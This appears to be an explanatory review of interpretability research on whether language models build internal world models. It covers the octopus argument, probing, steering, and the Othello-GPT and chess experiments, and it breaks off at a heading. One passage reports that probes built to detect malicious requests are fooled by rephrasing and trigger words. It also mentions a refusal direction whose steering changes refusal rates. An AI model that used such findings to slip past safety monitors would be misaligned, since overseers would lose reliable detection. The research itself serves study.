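# Do language models represent the world and morality internally? The evidence from probing, and what it says about form and meaning

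## What is the form-and-meaning objection, and how can it be tested inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers feed it passages from books, websites and computer code, have it guess the next word, and adjust its internal numbers after each guess to make the actual next word a little more likely. After trillions of words, the network can write essays and answer questions, including whether an act is wrong. Experts disagree about what it has learned. Some linguists hold that it has learned which words go together, but nothing about the things those words refer to. Other researchers think that no network could predict text so well without building some internal representation of the places, people and events the text describes. Both views concern the inside of the network, which researchers have been able to examine since the mid-2010s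 with a technique called probing. They record the numbers inside a model while it processes a sentence and check whether those numbers track something in the world.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

The best-known statement of the sceptical view is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). The paper defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. It defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker wants to achieve by talking. Formally, meaning is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that somebody can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

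Bender and Koller place conventional meaning between expression and intent, as the part that stays constant across all uses of an expression. A photographer who asks a sitter to "do a Napoleon" relies on the conventional meaning of the name, and then on the sitter's guess that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. Bender and Koller require only that conventional meaning have an interpretation, such as a way to check a sentence for truth against a model of the world, and they do not choose among theories of it. The relations from expression to intent and from expression to conventional meaning therefore both link language to something outside it, and a system trained on form alone has access only to the expressions.

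In the paper's famous thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, since that requires little beyond coherence. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt turned out. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but it can notice that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", recall how B answered similar messages, and reply "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful advice. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier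 replies seemed to make sense because A was supplying their meaning.

Bender and Koller also gave the emergency plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which responded, "You're not going to get away with this!" It completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five. They judged that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and they would argue that no pure language model could. In two tighter examples, the training data leave out exactly what the test asks for. In the first, a model that has seen all the Java code on a public repository, but never a program's inputs and outputs, must predict what a program will output. In the second, a model that has seen English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs must count how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller concede that both tests are unfair and explain that this is the point of them.

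### The prediction and the definition

The argument combines a prediction with a claim about what meaning is. The prediction, as Guerzhoy (2024) restates it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, is that more complicated queries would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding is. The claim about meaning does not depend on how the octopus answers. If meaning is a link to intents outside language, then a system that deals only in form fails to understand by definition, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that the proof is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others, and warns against treating it as the discovery of a defect in particular models that better engineering might fix.

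The prediction no longer holds for the models of 2026. They can add three and five, work out what an unfamiliar program will print, answer questions about photographs, and give sensible advice to someone using sticks to fend off a bear. Rote memory explains this poorly. Bender and Koller themselves pointed out that people keep forming new intents, so an octopus working from memory would need infinitely many stored replies. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take retrieval alone as the null hypothesis about such models. They argue that the evidence goes against it, because the models sometimes regurgitate their training text but also blend its patterns into new output.

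A defender of the octopus argument can answer that today's leading systems, unlike the octopus, learn from more than text. Many of them also learn from images, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, point out that training on human preference judgments adds a signal about successful communication that raw text does not contain. The answer is fair, since Bender and Koller allowed from the start that form together with some grounding, meaning a connection to things beyond words, might teach meaning. Base models are therefore the cleaner test. A base model has only learned to predict text, before any training on instructions or preferences, and one trained without images is about as close to the octopus as a real system can be. Such models can do simple sums too, so the prediction fails even for them. Their training data may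 still contain some grounding, however. Bender and Koller grant that public Java code includes unit tests, small checks that list a program's inputs beside the outputs it should give, and that a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial grounding.

The remaining claim is about what meaning is. Some critics have attacked the definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), for example, argues that "understanding" refers to several things, and that text is clearly enough for structural knowledge. Cheng and Cotterell have instead made the scepticism more precise, with a theorem that limits how often any reader given only an utterance can recover its intended meaning. Experiments cannot overturn a definition, but they can provide evidence about two other claims Bender and Koller make.

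The first is that the octopus gets by through matching new messages to old ones with similar wording. This is a hypothesis about mechanism, so we can test it by looking inside a model. The second is a reply to readers who suspect that a network's internal representations are already a kind of meaning. Bender and Koller answer that these representations capture similarity between words, which is only a weak reflection of meaning. They argue that the representations cannot count as intents, because they are not enough to build a catapult, or as conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations. The catapult argument, like the prediction, has not held up well. The argument about interpretations is still open, and it gives us a reason to look for internal structure that corresponds to something other than words.

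According to the moral version of the objection, a model trained on text has processed millions of sentences containing the words "cruel" and "unfair" but has never encountered cruelty or unfairness, so its judgment of an act reflects how people talk about such acts. Some critics also argue that the meaning of moral words depends on feeling, commitment or membership of a community, which would make it even harder to learn from text than the meaning of "coconut".

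### Hidden states, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Older systems did little beyond this lookup. They gave each word one fixed list, called a static word embedding, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. As Millière and Buckner recount, these lists already have surprising structure. For example, taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". But "bank" gets the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money, and averaging the lists for the words in a sentence loses the word order.

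A transformer goes on to revise the numbers through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for one layer as

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part contains many attention heads, which each bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that transforms the numbers at each position separately. The hidden state, also called an activation, is the list of numbers at a given position after a given layer. In a modern model it typically has thousands of entries. By the upper layers, the hidden state at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

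Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction v is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state h. The score of h along v, written v · h, is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts are stored this way, and substantial evidence against treating the hypothesis as a universal law.

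A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. The researcher collects sentences with known labels, runs them through the model without changing it, fits the probe on some of the recorded states and tests it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The simplest way to build one is the difference of means, which subtracts the average hidden state of one labeled group from that of the other.

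Suppose a model's hidden states had just two numbers. Three sentences that describe harmful acts have the states (3,1), (2,2) and (4,0), and three neutral ones have (0,1), (1,2) and (−1,0). The harmful sentences average (3,1) and the neutral ones (0,1), so the difference of means is (3,0). Its second entry is zero, so the probe uses only the first number, with a dividing line at 1.5, halfway between the two averages. All six sentences fall on the correct side. The probe would class a new sentence at (2.5,7) as harmful because 2.5 is more than 1.5, even though its second number is far outside the range of the sample.

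Suppose that every harmful sentence in the sample also contained the word "morally", that no neutral sentence did, and that the model's first number depended only on whether that word was present. The six points, the averages, the difference of (3,0) and the dividing line at 1.5 would all be the same as before, and the probe would still get six out of six. The arithmetic therefore can't distinguish this case from the original one. But here the researcher has built a detector of the word "morally". It would flag a sentence calling a nurse morally admirable and miss a poisoning described without the word.

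Real probes have failed in a similar way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that others had proposed for detecting malicious requests. The probes scored above 98% on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on another set of harmful requests. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets, mostly scoring above 95%.

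Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only about 21% of one such set as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the figure rose to 96%, which shows that the probe had relied on phrasing typical of harmful requests. Trigger words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process. These results are stronger evidence about the probes than about the models' representations, though Wang and colleagues take them as evidence about both. Superficial features were enough to separate the harmful and harmless training examples, and the probes were fitted to those features. A model could represent harm well without such a probe detecting it.

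### Interventions and sparse autoencoder features

Probing doesn't change the model, whereas an intervention changes a hidden state while the model runs so that researchers can see what happens to the output. In the two-number model, a researcher could take the sentence at (2.5,7) and add (−3,0), which moves it to (−0.5,7), on the neutral side. This is called steering, and in general it replaces h with h + αv, where the size of α sets how far the state moves along the direction v and its sign sets which way. Alternatively, the researcher could erase the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it, which leaves (0,7). If either change stops the model from calling the act harmful, the direction has some influence on its verdicts. Barez and colleagues describe a well-studied case in which researchers found a direction by subtracting the average state for requests a model complies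 with from the average for requests it refuses. Intervening along this direction strongly altered how often the model refused.

Another method, activation patching, takes the replacement from a different run. Millière and Buckner (2024) give an example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about the capital of France and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the same prompt about Germany, but replaces one component's activity with that component's saved activity from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carried information the model uses to pick the capital.

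All of this requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders work without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the hidden state has entries, and rebuilds each hidden state by adding together a few of them. If D is the dictionary and z the list of amounts, training minimises

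‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. Each learned direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The label is therefore a human (or automated) guess, and it needs the same checking as a probe's. The dictionary is not unique either: Barez and colleagues report that features can change when training restarts from different random numbers, and that a specific feature sometimes absorbs part of a more general one.

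### Four tests

Is the property decodable? A property is decodable if a probe can predict it, on sentences it was not fitted to, better than chance. Failure here counts for less than success, since the probe may be too simple. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give an example in which the answer depended on whether two tokens agreed. A probe that could also multiply two weighted sums together beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of model. (The points are hundredths of AUROC, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks true cases above false ones, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

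A language model computes its hidden states from the words it is given, so a probe on those states may be doing little more than recovering which words were there. One way to test this is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted prompts by how demanding a kind of thinking they call for, on a six-level scale from education research. Guessing would score 16.7%. Weighted word counts scored 73%, general-purpose sentence embeddings 62%, and probes on the model's hidden states 90%. Most of the probes' improvement over guessing was therefore available from the vocabulary, and the evidence about the model is the 17-point gap between the probes and the word counts.

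A harder test compares probes with text-only methods on requests whose wording was chosen to mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classified requests on three axes by the abilities they demand, and included 220 with deceptive surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 60.45% of these correctly on all three axes, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text-only methods.

A probe with enough capacity can also memorise an answer for every word instead of relying on what the model has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a measure of this called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, from a list of 45, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and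 Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same list and kept it wherever the word appeared. No fact about English could help predict these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

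The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the nonlinear probe could learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a major reason researchers mostly use linear probes.

The untrained-network baseline estimates how well a probe would score if the model had learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors, which do not depend on context, and passed them through an untrained network with the same function as ELMo's upper part. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the result, against 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. By accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. Selectivity differs more, at 20.6 for the untrained network, 26.0 for the first trained layer and 31.4 for the second. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and the probe can read it easily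 from the untrained network. It is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe's accuracy there has to come from something ELMo learned.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks resemble no real linguistic problem and only reward memorisation. A word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same label. Later researchers have adapted control tasks to their own confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might have been detecting only that position. All 50 probes at its main layers still beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The fault in the detector of "morally"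 lies in the choice of sentences, so none of these controls would have caught it. That probe is as simple as a probe can be and would do badly on random labels.

Being able to decode a property from a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare such a property to block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They report that mainstream theories of representation require the internal pattern to carry information about the feature and to influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and require the system to be capable of getting the feature wrong. Ordinary probing tests only whether the pattern carries the information. Testing whether it influences behaviour requires an intervention, and the work on models trained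 on moves in the board game Othello became well known largely because it included one.

Interventions can also give ambiguous results. If erasing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If steering does change the output, the added numbers may have disturbed several things at once, or pushed the model into a state that no real sentence would produce. These concerns matter less the more specifically a researcher predicts the change in advance.

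Another question is whether a direction represents the property under study or something that tends to occur with it. In ordinary text, harm often occurs with unpleasant words, violent subjects and the narrator's disapproval. A direction for unpleasantness in general would be decodable, and it could beat a word count and change a model's moral verdicts under steering, all without being a direction for harm. Researchers can test for this by choosing examples that separate the two. They can use harmful sentences without the word "morally" and harmless ones with it, or minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the property under study. The bomb and bread examples are close to a minimal pair. Steering can't replace these tests, because a correlated feature can also affect the output. If a model does rely on the word "morally" to reach a verdict, pushing along the direction for that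 word would change the verdict, just as pushing along a direction for harm would.

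## Does a model trained only on Othello moves keep track of the board?

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that at least one enemy disc lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and the enemy discs between the two ends flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

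A game transcript is just a list of the squares played. Suppose black starts with discs on D4 and E5, white starts on D5 and E4, and the transcript begins E3, D3. Black's disc on E3 traps the white disc on E4, which turns black. White's reply on D3 traps the black disc on D4, which turns white. White now holds D3, D4 and D5, and black holds E3, E4 and E5. The next legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, including the two that flipped, but the transcript contains only E3 and D3, with no colours.

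This makes Othello a convenient test of what a model can learn from form. The transcript is the form, the board lies outside it, and a researcher can compute the exact position behind every move, which nobody can do for ordinary prose. Random games express no one's communicative intent, so they can't settle whether Bender and Koller define meaning correctly. But researchers can use them to test whether a model relies only on matching sequences, and whether its hidden states track anything besides the moves.

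The idea came from a study of chess, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), in which Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a transformer on up to 200,000 games. The games were written in a notation where "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. If the text stops after "f1", the model has to predict where that piece goes, and the legal squares depend on the type of piece and what stands in its way. For the piece that actually moved next, the model predicted a legal square 97.7% of the time. Some versions of the training data also named the type of piece, so the researchers could prompt the model for the location of, say, a knight. The model gave a correct square every time for the type that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types. With only 15,000 training games, accuracy for the type that moved next fell to 91.3%. These tests measure only the model's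 output, so they don't show how the model produces it.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internal activations of a model they called Othello-GPT. It has eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are already full when play begins. The tokens don't indicate that C4 is next to B4. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, with no strategy to learn.

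On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. For a copy trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the rate was 5.17%. Counting only top predictions makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it also gives some probability to other moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

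To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, on sequences the model could not have encountered. Memorised sequences would not have helped, even though some positions that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, because the model is trained only on moves, not positions.

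Li and colleagues then trained linear probes, and nonlinear probes with a single hidden layer, to classify every square as black, white or empty from the hidden state. The table shows the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer. Guessing "empty" for every square would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
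| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, but a flexible probe may compute the board itself rather than read it from the network, which is the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the extreme case, a probe could recover the list of moves from the hidden state and replay the game. The untrained network provides partial evidence against this. It also preserves some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe, with the same capacity, got about a quarter of the squares wrong on it.

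### Flipping a disc inside the model

Intervening on the model gives a better answer. In the position after E3 and D3, black has five legal moves: C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. Suppose the disc on D3 were black instead of white. C2 would become illegal because it would no longer trap a white disc. D6 would become legal because the white discs on D5 and D4 would lie between it and D3. If the model uses an internal record of the board, then changing D3 to black in that record, without changing the transcript, should remove C2 from the model's predictions and add D6.

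To make such a change, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden state x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading of x is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. They edited the hidden state only at the most recent move, but they did so after layer 4 and again after every later layer. One edit was not enough, because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier positions that still reflects the real game. In one case they describe, the very next layer restored the disc's original colour.

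They scored each edit by taking the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. In the example above, a model unaffected by the edit would make two errors, C2 and D6. Over 1,000 test positions, predictions made without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. With the edit, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board, and there the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

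The impossible boards are the most informative part of the experiment. No transcript leads to them, so the model has no similar game to use. An edit that merely disturbed the model might well remove some legal moves from its predictions, but would be very unlikely to replace them with the right new ones.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find out which discs a prediction depends on. They flipped each disc in turn and recorded how much the move's probability changed. In the model trained on random games, the discs that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Many other discs also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

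Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, retold the experiment as a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow outside a window listens to two people calling out their Othello moves, and starts calling legal moves too. The players find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the pieces on their board. When one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li declines to say whether the crow understands the game.

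The crow is in much the same situation as Bender and Koller's octopus, but the octopus gets by on recalling how B answered similar messages. Othello-GPT does not work that way, at least not in general, or it would have failed on the withheld opening and the impossible boards. Nor do its hidden states capture only similarity between words. They can be read as claims about particular squares, and anyone with a board can check whether the claims are true. (Whether that is enough for meaning depends on one's theory of meaning, which a later section takes up.)

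### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes was still puzzling, because if models generally store concepts as directions, the colour of a disc ought to be stored as one. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the explanation in about a weekend's work and described it in a 2023 post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Some neurons in the model were active on every other move. One in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same two discs with their colours swapped on even-numbered moves.

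A little algebra shows why a linear probe fails here. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

| Disc | To move | m | t | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | Black |
| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | White |
| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | White |

The disc is black when m and t are equal, so its colour is given by the product m × t. A linear probe given these two numbers can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c, and classify the disc as black if the sum is above some cutoff. The sum is a + b + c or −a − b + c when the disc is black, and a − b + c or −a + b + c when it is white. Both pairs average c. No choice of weights can put both black sums above a cutoff and both white sums below it, because the black average would then be higher than the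 white one.

A single hidden layer is enough to work out a disc's colour from m and t. The absolute value of m + t is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and two simple units can compute it, with one outputting m + t when that is positive and the other outputting −(m + t) when that is positive. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned something like this. The idea also explains why the linear probes did so badly. About 47% of squares were occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the best linear probe.

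Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy on the same model, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" stayed at about 75%. Always guessing the most common state for each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%. They also found a simpler way to steer the model. Adding a direction to the hidden state at each layer flipped a disc and cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

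The new result removes most of the worry about flexible probes, since a weighted sum can't replay a game of Othello. But a probe might still score well even if the hidden states didn't reflect flips, because the transcript shows which squares are full and whose turn it was when each was filled, and many discs keep their original colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that researchers should compare any probe's score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already allow. In Othello, the rules limit how accurate a prediction that ignores flips can be. Every move flips at least one disc, and such a prediction would give that disc the same colour before and after the move, so it would be wrong on one of the two boards. That averages at least half an error per board, or about 0.8% of the 64 squares. The best linear probe for mine and yours was wrong on only 0.4%, so the hidden states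 must reflect flips as well.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white are the obvious categories to a person, but researchers who had tried only linear probes for them would have concluded that Othello-GPT hardly represents the board. The same mistake could happen with any concept that a model encodes differently from the way people label it.

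### Where the model uses the board

Nanda and colleagues also traced part of how the model works out the state of the board. In the first layer, attention heads pass along which squares have already been played. A probe for whether a square is empty is 76.8% accurate before that step and 98.9% accurate after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also has directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting one of them changes the model's predictions roughly as if that disc had not flipped.

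The model's internal board does not fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the internal board in positions after move 30, average errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to have more than one way to predict legal moves. The next section covers whether these add up to a model of the game or to many separate rules of thumb.

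Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, followed up Nanda's post and found the same mine-and-yours code, with 99.5% accuracy in an eight-layer model they trained. When they edited one layer at a time, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect on the next move, even though the probes were about as accurate there as anywhere, probably because the model had already used the information by then.

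One of their smallest models, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the large model. But editing the board representation in these small models did not change their moves, so they were not using it. A model with four layers and one head did use it, a difference that probes alone would not have shown.

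### Chess and the skill of the players

Random Othello games are an unusually favourable case because they cover the possible positions evenly, there are millions of them, and the transcript completely determines the state of the board. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results applying their methods to the Othello model trained on human games. One possible reason was the small size of that dataset, so Karvonen trained chess models on 16 million human games played on Lichess, 120 times as many as in the larger of the two championship Othello collections. The models predict a transcript one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers, makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and scores 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its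 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn.

Linear probes on this model identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% on an untrained network. As in Othello, the probes separated the pieces into mine and yours. Karvonen then took a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board with the piece missing, mostly because it still moved that piece. With the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal on that board. The effect is real but messier than in Othello, and the edit also made the model's record of other pawns less distinct.

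More surprisingly, a linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Chess ratings measure skill, and Karvonen's training transcripts did not include them. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so some of the difference in skill is easy to pick up from the text, but far from all of it. Knowing how good the players are would help a model predict their next moves, and the model seems to have learned to estimate their skill just from being trained on prediction.

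Karvonen also computed a skill direction by subtracting the model's average activations on weak players' games from those on strong players' games. In normal games, adding this direction raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, which suggests that the model had been continuing them as weak players would. The direction may partly track how odd the moves look, since weak play and random play are both odd. Either way, the model had learned something about the people who produced the text as well as the board.

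### Do seven models that agree show grounding?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without anyone pairing moves with positions. They present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller.

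Their main measurement compares the hidden states of two models without using the board. They take the models' final hidden states, F₁ and F₂, on the same sequences of moves, and look for a matrix W that makes WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. The supervised version uses known pairs of states from the same point in the same game, while the unsupervised version finds the match from the overall shape of the two sets of states. The score is the cosine similarity between the matched states, which is 1 (or 100%) when they point in the same direction. It measures how similar the two models are, not how many squares either one gets right. Across the pairs of models they report, the unsupervised scores run from 72.6% to 97.2%.

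High similarity between two models can't be evidence that either has the board right, because they can agree and both be wrong. The highest similarity score, 97.2%, is for BART and Mistral when trained on only 20,000 random games. At that stage, BART's top prediction was an illegal move 31.7% of the time, and Mistral's was illegal 34.4% of the time.

The result also does little to challenge Bender and Koller's argument. Two octopuses tapping the same cable might develop similar internal states because they learn from the same messages, without either learning what a coconut is. The result is still interesting because quite different architectures seem to arrive at similar representations of the same data. Yuan and Søgaard also show examples in which the square represented most similarly to the predicted move is next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learn some of the board's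 geometry, but it falls far short of showing that they identify positions.

Unsupervised matching could in principle be a serious test of Bender and Koller's view. In their dog example, nothing links the English text to the photographs. The equivalent test for Othello would be to match a model's hidden states to pictures of boards, without any labelled pairs, and count how many squares were correct. In Li's and Nanda's probing experiments, however, the researchers supplied the pairs of hidden states and real boards.

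## Is that a model of the game, or many separate rules of thumb?

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board in its hidden states and uses that representation to pick moves, but not how it computes the board. A person would set up the four starting discs and replay the game, applying one rule about flips to every square. A network could get nearly the same answers from thousands of small rules, each covering a few squares and each right most of the time. Such a collection might fail badly wherever none of its rules applied.

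### Neurons with one small rule each

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the steps Othello-GPT uses to compute the board. One rule they found in its first two layers marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and the opponent has just played A4. This is a sensible guess. D4 is a centre square and never empty, so the discs from A4 to D4 form an unbroken line, and if the opponent has another disc further along it, everything in between flips. But the opponent may have played A4 to trap discs on a diagonal, with no other disc in that row. Then nothing in the row flips and the rule is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that in such cases the model takes longer to reach the correct state for B4 and C4, but other rules outweigh the mistake in later layers.

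Later layers contain neurons for legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, then looked for neurons that are active only when a pattern allowing one particular move is on the board. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 if the neuron is active in every such case and in no others. In layers 4 to 6, neurons scoring above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Other neurons respond mostly to the move number, which helps because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early on. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

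In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A rule in their format reads "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", with rows numbered from 0. This is one way for C0 to be a legal move, since a disc there would trap the one on D1. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

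Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions where that pattern made it legal. Where a different pattern made the same move legal, it fell that far in only 7.9%. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but the model usually has some other way to find the move. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that do not follow rules of this kind and that carry changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board. "Bag of heuristics" fairly describes much of Othello-GPT, but not all of it.

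### Two routes to the same position

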